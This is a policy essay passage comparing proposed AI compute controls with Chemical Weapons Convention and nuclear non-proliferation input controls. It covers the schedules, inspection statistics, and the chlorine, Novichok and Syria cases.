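# Input controls on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and AI

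## What it means to control an input rather than a capability

Governments restrain some dangerous technologies by controlling what goes into them. Chemical companies declare their production of chemicals that could be used to make nerve agents, and states open their stocks of uranium and plutonium to international inspectors. In October 2022 the United States applied this approach to computing by barring sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers now propose limiting AI itself by limiting the computation developers use to build it.

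Controlling an input to AI, such as chips, is appealing because a direct ban on a dangerous capability would be hard to enforce. Suppose a group of governments agreed that nobody may hold an AI system able to guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen. Such a system is a computer file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with access can copy the file easily and without leaving a physical trace, and in most cases the same file also has many lawful uses, such as writing software and translating letters. Chips are physical objects that a customs officer can count. It is an open question whether a rule on chips can achieve what a ban on the files could not, since nobody could enforce it.

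An *input control* is a rule on something needed to make a dangerous product, rather than on the product or the knowledge behind it. For example, Article III of the 1968 nuclear treaty, in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, lets parties supply enriched uranium or plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under international inspection. A *possession ban* forbids holding the end product, even one shell that sits in a warehouse and is never fired. The clearest case is Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the US State Department's *General Obligations*, where each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons.

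A *chokepoint* is a step in production that every maker must go through and that few suppliers control. One example is printing the finest circuits on leading chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists among several steps that a small number of firms dominate. *Dual-use* describes anything with both peaceful and prohibited uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

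### What it takes to train a model

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that a program combines with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Running the trained model, called inference, does not change the weights.

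Both activities consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. *Compute* means both this arithmetic and the chips that perform it, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Firms first developed GPUs to draw images, and the chips can do very many of these operations at once.

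Training a leading model needs a large installation, as a rough calculation shows. Data-centre chips reached a rate of 10^15 FLOP a second some years ago. Ten thousand such chips running without pause for ninety days perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take one chip almost 2,500 years. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them close together, with fast links between them. Clusters have grown since early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers of tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings the size of several football fields and drawing up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households.

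Developers spend on this scale because researchers have found that a model's basic performance improves smoothly, along a power law, as its size, training data and training compute increase. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The compute that a given sum buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

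That physical bulk makes compute easier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, because large data centres need land, cooling and power; excludable, because whoever has the chips can stop others from using them; and quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed measured. The concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a lesser degree. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute.

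According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers still takes many chips, and by 2024 most AI compute already went to running models rather than training them. But a small group that wants one working copy for one purpose needs far fewer. A rule on large installations can therefore reach the training of a leading model and its mass use but miss a single copy in the wrong hands.

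### Why a ban on holding a capability is hard to enforce

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies in many places from the start, because the developer loads the weights onto many chips at once and saves intermediate versions. Barnett argues that even if a company obeyed a government order to delete a dangerous model, the government might be unable to show a rival state that no copy survived. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole training run would not rule out a copy, because someone with the hardware could try to extract the weights from its stray signals, and the developer is better placed to do so than any outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that a workable regime has to prevent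 the training of such models.

Barnett agrees with Klyman and Piliero that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer releases it openly, but they disagree about what governments should do. The conclusion suits Barnett's position, because he wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Klyman and Piliero accept it even though they reject the attempt to lock AI development down and favour agreed norms of behaviour.

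Someone who obtains a nuclear bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, and Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which design information alone did not lead to a weapon. Anyone with an AI model's weights, however, can skip the expensive training stage. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation of the comparison between compute and uranium, and see it as a reason to guard weights before they leak.

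A possession ban defined by capability raises a separate problem, because it would require showing that a model lacks the capability, and nobody can currently do that. The international debate on "red lines" for AI already concentrates on capabilities. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), developers would have to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market. Campaigners want these lines to cover capabilities including offensive hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a rule governs sale rather than possession, but a possession ban would need the same evidence. Testing can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test shows only that particular testers, using particular prompts and a particular amount of extra training, did not get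 the model to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities as currently infeasible.

Developers also do not always choose the capabilities their systems end up with. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what it would take for a state to guarantee that its AI systems lack abilities likely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Such abilities may emerge as a by-product of general improvement, in which case a developer would have to remove or suppress them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because someone who holds the weights can undo the refusals cheaply.

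States already outlaw possession of some files, such as classified documents, and prosecute the holders they catch. A ban on possessing AI models could work the same way within one country, and it would deter companies with offices and shareholders. It would be weaker where a single surviving copy matters, or where a rival will comply only if it can be confident that others are complying. Weapons treaties have to give rivals that confidence, which is why their drafters focused so heavily on materials that inspectors can find and measure.

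### The two weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, implements the convention. OPCW inspections cover listed toxic chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids every party to manufacture or acquire a nuclear weapon, except the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the other parties use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under its safeguards, as described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, states declare the type, quantity and location of their nuclear material, and the agency verifies the declarations. The IAEA reports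 that it did this in 190 states in 2024.

Writers on AI have drawn mostly on nuclear rather than chemical weapons controls. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several apply the logic of input control, treating chips and their chokepoints as the equivalent of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose digital technology that is hard to detect and that private firms are developing quickly and in an uncertain direction. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where a policy will not transfer, because finding out why is itself a lesson. This reply supports studying the treaties but leaves open whether a chip rule could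 do for AI what material controls do for weapons, which depends on what the control is meant to do.

### Three ways of standing in for a ban

An input control might *replace* a possession ban in law, so that the law restricted the input but did not forbid holding the dangerous product. Neither weapons treaty works like this, since both also ban the weapon, but several AI proposals come close. In the regime that Barnett considers, states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let people go on using existing models, on the assumption that those are not catastrophically dangerous. A developer could then build a dangerous model below the limit without breaking the compute rule, while one who exceeded the limit to build something harmless would break it. The control is therefore only as good as the match between compute and danger,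 and Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

An input control might instead supply evidence that states are keeping a ban, as it does in both treaties. Under Article III of the nuclear treaty, safeguards serve "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of the promise not to build weapons. The OPCW likewise states that the Convention's lists identify the chemicals that inspectors check and do not define a chemical weapon. Missing plutonium is then a sign of a breach, but the breach itself is having a weapon or trying to make one.

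For AI, this role requires a ban to verify and an input that someone other than the suspected party can measure. Neither condition is met at present, and no treaty yet forbids holding an AI capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is hopeful, and sets out methods that should allow inspectors to check any rule that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code. Existing practice is far behind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming the compute figures that companies report.

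Lastly, an input control might only delay a capability. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rules on compute may influence when a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose, rather than whether it does. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation, and the estimates Barnett cites for the yearly reduction run from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a tenth of that in about two years at the low end, or in about seven months at the high end. Any fixed limit would lose effect at that pace, and the range is too wide to predict with confidence how long a given limit would delay a capability.

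Barnett proposes restricting research as well, and thinks some restriction would likely be necessary to delay AI progress by more than a few months. Such a rule is not an input control as defined above, because it restricts knowledge. If he is right, controlling chips alone would delay progress by only a few months, and the value of that delay would depend on what governments do with it. Sastry and colleagues propose that governments use the more powerful computers still under control to prepare defences against AI systems that will later run on ordinary machines.

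A control can do one of these jobs well and another badly. An inspector who reliably notices missing uranium within weeks provides good evidence, but the world then has only as much time to act as the bomb-maker still needs to finish. The test for controls on chemicals, nuclear material and chips is therefore whether anything besides the input rule forbids the product, whether counting the input could reveal that a party had made the product, and how long a determined maker would need to evade the count.

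## How the Chemical Weapons Convention lists and inspects precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Eight states declared stocks totalling 72,304 tonnes. According to the OPCW's (2025) report on its work in 2024, its inspectors have verified the destruction of all but about three tonnes, which states withdrew for permitted uses. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023.

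The inspectors' main task now is to make sure that nobody builds new stocks of chemical weapons, and 200 of their 229 inspections in 2024 were at industrial sites. This is difficult because ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals to make ink, plastics and medicines.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the Convention treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The rule covers precursors used at any stage of production. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical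 weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in water-based inks and is also a precursor of sulphur mustard, a blister agent. A drum of it is an industrial supply in an ink factory, but it is already a chemical weapon if an army holds it to make mustard, even if the army has made no mustard and has no shell to put it in. An ink firm that kept a hundred times more than it could ever use would also have a problem, whatever purpose it claimed, because the quantity would not match that purpose. This quantity test matters because inspectors can measure a stock but cannot observe its owner's intentions. A similar test would do little for a rule on AI weights, since one copy of a model is enough for almost any purpose.

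Police may hold tear gases such as CS, and 137 states have declared that they possess riot control agents. But according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, Article I forbids the parties to use such agents as a method of warfare. In 2024 two laboratories working for the OPCW found CS in a grenade shell and trench soil that Ukraine had collected near its front line.

The criterion covers chemicals not yet invented, as well as common ones, such as chlorine, that appear on no treaty list. But no inspectorate could check the purpose of every toxic chemical in every factory, so the drafters added the schedules, three lists that determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. The criterion still bans holding an unlisted chemical as a weapon.

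### How the schedules sort chemicals

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives states guidelines for deciding which chemicals to list. States weigh a chemical's danger against its ordinary commercial use, without a fixed formula.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use: those that states have developed or used as weapons (such as the nerve agent sarin), their close chemical relatives, and precursors only one step from such an agent. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an illustrated guide for diplomats, lists "nothing" as the civil products that firms make from the Schedule 1 precursors.

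Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk, either because they are toxic or because they are important in making an agent, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Thiodiglycol is one example.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that states have used as weapons, or that are important for making them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Triethanolamine, for example, is a precursor of a nitrogen mustard, but manufacturers also use it in personal care and car products. Phosgene, a choking agent used in the First World War, is also listed there because firms use it to make foams and plastics.

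The Convention controls phosgene less strictly than thiodiglycol, even though phosgene is lethal as it is and thiodiglycol must first be converted into another chemical. This is a compromise, because phosgene has a large civil market and strict controls would burden a large industry, so controls of this kind are weakest on the dangerous inputs that are also the most useful.

Many entries name whole families of related chemicals, so the lists cover more chemicals than they have entries. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the Convention, an OPCW database holds 35,942 scheduled chemicals, of which states declared only 2,236 between 1997 and the end of 2023. States did not amend the lists until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they added nerve agents that include the Novichok group. The general purpose criterion already covered those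 agents, but until then states had no duty to declare them as scheduled chemicals.

### The limits on each list

Schedule 1 is the only list that limits how much a whole country may have. Under Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks.

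A party that produces these chemicals must make most of them at a single small-scale facility that it has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the larger vessels may not exceed 500 litres in total. One further site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare their production. The rules limit equipment as well as the amount of chemical so that a state could not quickly turn its lawful facility into a weapons plant.

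For the other lists, the treaty sets a quantity above which a site must declare its activity and, in most cases, a higher quantity above which inspectors may visit, but it sets no ceiling. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* gives the Schedule 2 figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* gives those for Schedule 3, and its *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* gives the declaration thresholds for unscheduled chemicals. NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the inspection level for unscheduled chemicals.

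| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g, or any amount if for protective purposes | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
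| Schedule 2, precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes |

The last two rows cover what the treaty calls discrete organic chemicals, meaning all carbon compounds except carbon's oxides and sulphides and metal carbonates. These chemicals are not on any schedule. The UK government (2016) explains in its inspection guidance to firms that the plants matter because their versatile equipment could make other things. The Convention is therefore controlling production capacity at these sites. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because sarin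 contains phosphorus and fluorine, and sulphur mustard contains sulphur.

### One factory's year

A British factory that used 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink would have to declare that use and would be open to inspection, because thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor.

In 2024, the firm had to report its plans for 2025 to the British national authority, a unit in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that collects information from about 350 organisations a year. At least 60 days before the year began, the authority had to send the OPCW a declaration of anticipated activity, stating how many tonnes of the chemical the factory expected to use and when. If the firm later planned extra work with the chemical, the government had to declare it at least five days before the work started.

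By 31 March 2026 the government had to submit a second declaration, covering 2025. It had to give the site's address and owner, the plants there, their main activities and capacity, how much thiodiglycol the site had consumed, imported or exported, and for what purpose. If the factory had sold some, the declaration also had to give the type of buyer and, for a direct export, the country. A site that falls below the threshold must keep declaring if it passed it in any of the previous three years.

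A site that declares for the first time should receive its first inspection within a year. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sets the frequency of later inspections based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities in store, the plant's capacity and how easily it could be converted to weapons work. No site may receive more than two routine inspections a year. The timing of each inspection must be unpredictable, but the Secretariat must give the government at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives at the site.

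The team may stay for up to 96 hours to verify that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals unlawfully, that its use of thiodiglycol matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted any to weapons. Inspectors can follow the chemical from the delivery bay through the storage tanks and pipes to the outside of the reaction vessels, and on to the waste plant. They compare what they see with the purchase and production records. If they ask to see other parts of the site, the firm and government must give access under an agreement for that site, or under rules that let them protect commercial secrets.

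The Convention also provides for inspectors to take samples at Schedule 2 sites and check them for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they seldom do. In 2024 they visited 42 Schedule 2 sites but took samples at only six industrial sites of any kind, so at least 36 of the Schedule 2 visits relied on records, interviews and what inspectors could see.

In their report, inspectors either accept the declaration or note what is wrong with it. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no unresolved uncertainty about compliance at any industrial site. Eleven of the 200 inspections raised issues needing further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations sent three teams to sites that should not have been on the list. Routine inspections therefore often find faults in declarations, but in 2024 they found no weapons work. One would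 expect this result if all the declared plants were complying, but also if cheats were working elsewhere.

Inspections are lighter for the large industries. A computer picks Schedule 3 sites at random, weighted by geography and what the Secretariat knows about each plant. The government gets at least 120 hours' notice, the visit lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors may see records only where they and the government agree that it would help. States report how much of a Schedule 3 chemical they make, import and export, but not how much is consumed or who uses it. Each site gives its output only as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. Inspectors therefore cannot draw up a balance that would show a few missing tonnes.

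### How many sites the inspectors reach

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were subject to inspection. The 200 inspections that year covered a much larger share of some groups of sites than of others.

| Type of site | Liable to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
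| Other plants (unscheduled organic chemicals) | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit the average Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years and the average unscheduled plant about every 32 years. If an unscheduled plant had the same chance of a visit every year, it would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit in a decade. That may be enough to worry a large company, which exposure would ruin. But a government that wanted to misuse one plant for a single year would face about a 3 per cent chance of a visit in that year.

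Both money and the treaty limit inspections. In any one country, inspections of Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled plants may not exceed 20 a year, or three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared, whichever is lower. India declared 642 such sites in 2023, according to NACWC. The formula would allow 35 visits, so the cap of 20 applies, and inspectors would need about 32 years to see every site once. The rule spreads the burden between countries, but each site's chance of a visit falls as a country's chemical industry grows.

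The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 200 by 2024. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists five inspections in Britain in 2025: three at plants making unscheduled chemicals, one at the country's Schedule 1 facility at Porton Down and one at a store of old chemical weapons. There were no inspections at Schedule 2 sites, compared with three the year before. The number of British organisations declaring Schedule 3 production fell from 11 in 1997 to none in 2025, so chemicals still in wide use can drop out of a country's site inspections when production moves abroad.

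This system depends on states declaring their activities. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states that declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026, plus six that reported having nothing to declare. A year earlier the figures were 69 and seven, and another 21 states with something to declare did so late.

### Trade in listed chemicals

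Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that remain outside the Convention. The restrictions on trade with them are the part of the system most like an ordinary embargo, and how strict they are depends on the chemical's schedule.

Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties, for permitted purposes. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on. Since April 2000, parties have also had to refuse all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, which gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to join. Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-parties if the receiving government certifies that it will use them only for permitted purposes and will not re-export them, and names the quantities, uses and end users. Seven parties declared such exports to three non-parties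 for 2023. The OPCW cannot verify these certificates by inspection, because it has no right to inspect factories in countries that have not joined.

When one party to the Convention exports a scheduled chemical to another, both states report the transfer, so their figures should match. In 2023, both sides reported 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers. For Schedules 2 and 3, however, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in the 2023 returns, or 70 per cent, did not match. The mismatches involved 89 states.

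Most of these gaps probably have ordinary causes. One government might count a cargo when it crosses the border and another when it clears customs, or a ship might leave in December and arrive in January. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the parties tried to remove one cause in 2008 by agreeing that an import, in declarations, means the physical movement of the chemical into one state's territory from another's. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) added guidance on how governments should contact the Secretariat to resolve a discrepancy without revealing confidential data. The Secretariat also follows up with the states concerned.

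Even so, fifteen years after the 2008 decision, the two governments' reports still did not match for most of the larger trades. An inspector looking for diverted precursors would have to find the suspicious mismatch among hundreds of innocent ones. The contrast with Schedule 1 suggests that double reporting works when transfers are few and both governments must give notice in advance, but fails in bulk trade that officials add up after the year ends.

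### National laws

The Convention binds states, so it reaches firms and terrorist groups only through national law. Article VI requires each party to ensure that people under its jurisdiction hold toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes, and Article VII requires it to make the treaty's prohibitions criminal offences. In effect, each party has to put the general purpose criterion into its own law.

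The OPCW (2026) reports that 131 of the 193 parties have laws covering all the basic measures it looks for. Another 36 cover only some, and 26 have passed no law or have told the OPCW nothing. An earlier OPCW count found that 110 parties had laws fully providing for inspectors to enter sites, and 12 more had laws that partly did. A country with no chemical industry may have little to inspect, but it can still have traders, ports and warehouses. Without such laws, its prosecutors may have no specific offence to charge someone with for stockpiling precursors.

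British law goes further than the treaty's minimum. Anyone producing, possessing or using Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, with some exemptions for safety and medical research, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. For Schedules 2 and 3, Britain also collects national totals with no lower limit. In 2025, 253 organisations reported activity too small for a site declaration. The OPCW would not know about this activity if national officials did not include it in the totals.

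### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors go only to places that a state has declared, so a government intending to cheat would use another building. Under Article IX, any party that suspects another of a breach may therefore ask the OPCW's Director-General to send a challenge inspection team to any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The request must set out the grounds for concern. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The team must arrive in the shortest time possible, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and the inspected state may limit what the team sees inside but may not turn it away.

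No state had used the procedure by the end of 2024. The OPCW reports no request that year, although its staff continued to train for an inspection. In the treaty's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States of a breach at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for inspectors.

Governments have probably avoided requesting these inspections because of the risks to themselves. To justify a request, a government may have to reveal intelligence. If the team finds nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the evidence in time, that state can claim that inspectors have cleared it. It may also request an inspection in return. Some officials and analysts warned early on that the procedure would lose its power to deter if nobody used it. Supporters can reply that the possibility of an inspection may have discouraged some violations,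 which is hard to prove or disprove. The Convention's only general right to search for undeclared plants has never been used, and its inspectors have spent nearly three decades checking sites that states declared.

### What the Australia Group adds

Countries that export chemicals also coordinate controls outside the treaty through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Union. It began in 1985 after investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained ingredients through ordinary trade. Members agree on common lists of goods and require exporters to obtain a licence for them under national law. They share information about refusals, and a member should consult the country that refused a sale before approving one that is essentially the same.

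The group fills three gaps in the Convention. Its list of precursors includes some that are on none of the Convention's schedules. It also controls equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors, valves and pumps, which the treaty's trade rules do not cover. Its members license exports before the goods leave, so officials can stop a suspicious order. The OPCW learns of most trade months later from annual returns, where a mismatch is at best a clue.

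The Australia Group has no treaty or inspectors, and its members decide how strictly to apply its lists. Some developing countries object that it restricts sales to states that joined the Convention and accepted its inspections expecting freer trade in chemicals in return. China and Russia, both large chemical producers, are not members. A buyer refused in Germany or Japan may therefore find a seller elsewhere, and the controls work best for goods that few countries outside the group can make.

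## Chlorine, Novichok and Syria's undeclared chemicals

Governments have used chemical weapons several times since the Convention took effect in 1997, despite routine inspections of chemical plants. Syrian government helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine, which is on none of the schedules. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that the parties had not yet added to the schedules. Syria's government also hid chemical munitions and precursors from inspectors after promising to declare everything.

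### Chlorine

The German army killed large numbers of soldiers with chlorine, a choking gas, at Ypres in 1915. Industry now produces tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, paper, medicines and drinking water. Listing it in Schedule 3, beside phosgene, would require producers to report their annual output in broad ranges, but those figures would not show that an army had taken a few cylinders from a water company's store.

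Investigators have blamed Syrian government forces for at least six chlorine attacks.

| Date of attack | Place | Who attributed it, and when | Months from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Joint UN and OPCW team, August 2016 | 28 |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Joint UN and OPCW team, August 2016 | 17 |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Joint UN and OPCW team, October 2016 | 19 |
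| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | OPCW team, April 2020 | 36 |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | OPCW team, April 2021 | 38 |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | OPCW team, January 2023 | 57 |

According to the investigators, a helicopter dropped a cylinder in Ltamenah that broke through a hospital roof and affected at least 30 people. In Douma, two cylinders hit apartment buildings, and the gas killed 43 people whom the team identified by name. In January 2026, the OPCW published a further report blaming Syrian forces for a chemical attack.

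The reports took longer after 2017 partly because of a dispute over who could investigate. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team, weeks after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's own fact-finders could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to name the attacker. In June 2018 the Convention's parties voted, over Russia's opposition, to give the OPCW that authority.

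Syria's former government denied the attacks, and Russia said rebels staged the one in Douma. Two former OPCW inspectors publicly challenged how the organisation handled the Douma evidence. The 2023 report considered the staging theory and found no concrete information to support it. Its conclusion is based on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires.

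The absence of chlorine from the schedules did not affect the legal case, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council relied on the criterion in July 2020, when it gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision, as quoted in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), included "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". Syria therefore did not have to declare chlorine it held for treating water, but it did have to declare the same gas in the same kind of cylinder if the air force intended to drop it.

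Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The United States, Britain and France had already bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites a week after the Douma attack, without authorization from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

Putting chlorine on a schedule would probably not have saved anyone in Douma, because inspectors cannot track every cylinder of such a widely used gas. The general purpose criterion gave the parties clear legal grounds to condemn Syria, but investigators could apply it only after the attacks, when they had cylinders, samples and witnesses to examine. If the treaty had controlled only listed inputs, Syria's stock of chlorine weapons would not have violated it.

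### Novichok

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Both survived. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed this in April. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess and her partner fell ill in nearby Amesbury after he found a perfume bottle containing the same agent. She died on 8 July. Britain has charged three Russian intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack, and Russia denies involvement.

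Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, described it publicly in 1992, a few months before states began signing the Convention, but governments left the agents off the schedules. Some seem to have feared that open discussion would spread knowledge of them. In 2009 the US State Department told its diplomats, in a cable that later leaked, not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's account. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

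The Salisbury attack changed this. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of agents to Schedule 1, and Russia later made its own proposal. The parties adopted the Western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and more than 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

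Throughout that time the general purpose criterion still obliged any party holding a Novichok as a weapon to declare and destroy it. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes, which included no Novichok agents. The Salisbury attack came less than six months later. If Britain is right that Russia sent the attackers, Russia had broken its most basic duty under the treaty while inspectors were correctly certifying the destruction of everything it had declared.

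Before Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020, a laboratory testing gas masks or antidotes could make small amounts of one without being subject to the schedule's rules on reporting, quantities and transfers. Listing the agents closed that gap and gave national officials a specific entry to include in licensing rules. But it would not have exposed a secret laboratory whose government was willing to lie about it.

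The new entries also did not cover every agent of this type. On 20 August 2020, ten weeks after they took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. OPCW-designated laboratories found in his samples a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules. Listing whole families of chemicals makes it harder to escape the schedules by altering a molecule, but such entries cannot cover every variant, and only the general purpose criterion applies to the ones they miss.

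Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats in response to the Salisbury attack, and its allies expelled more than 100 others. No party requested a challenge inspection in Russia. Inspectors would have needed to know where to look for a quantity small enough to fit in a bottle, and Russia would have had time to move it. Materials controls work best against programmes that need far more material than an assassination does.

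### What Syria left out of its declaration

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people according to US intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* recounts that the United States had threatened air strikes and Russia had pressed Syria to join. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped them out of Syria in 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW later verified that other states had destroyed them all. Its inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

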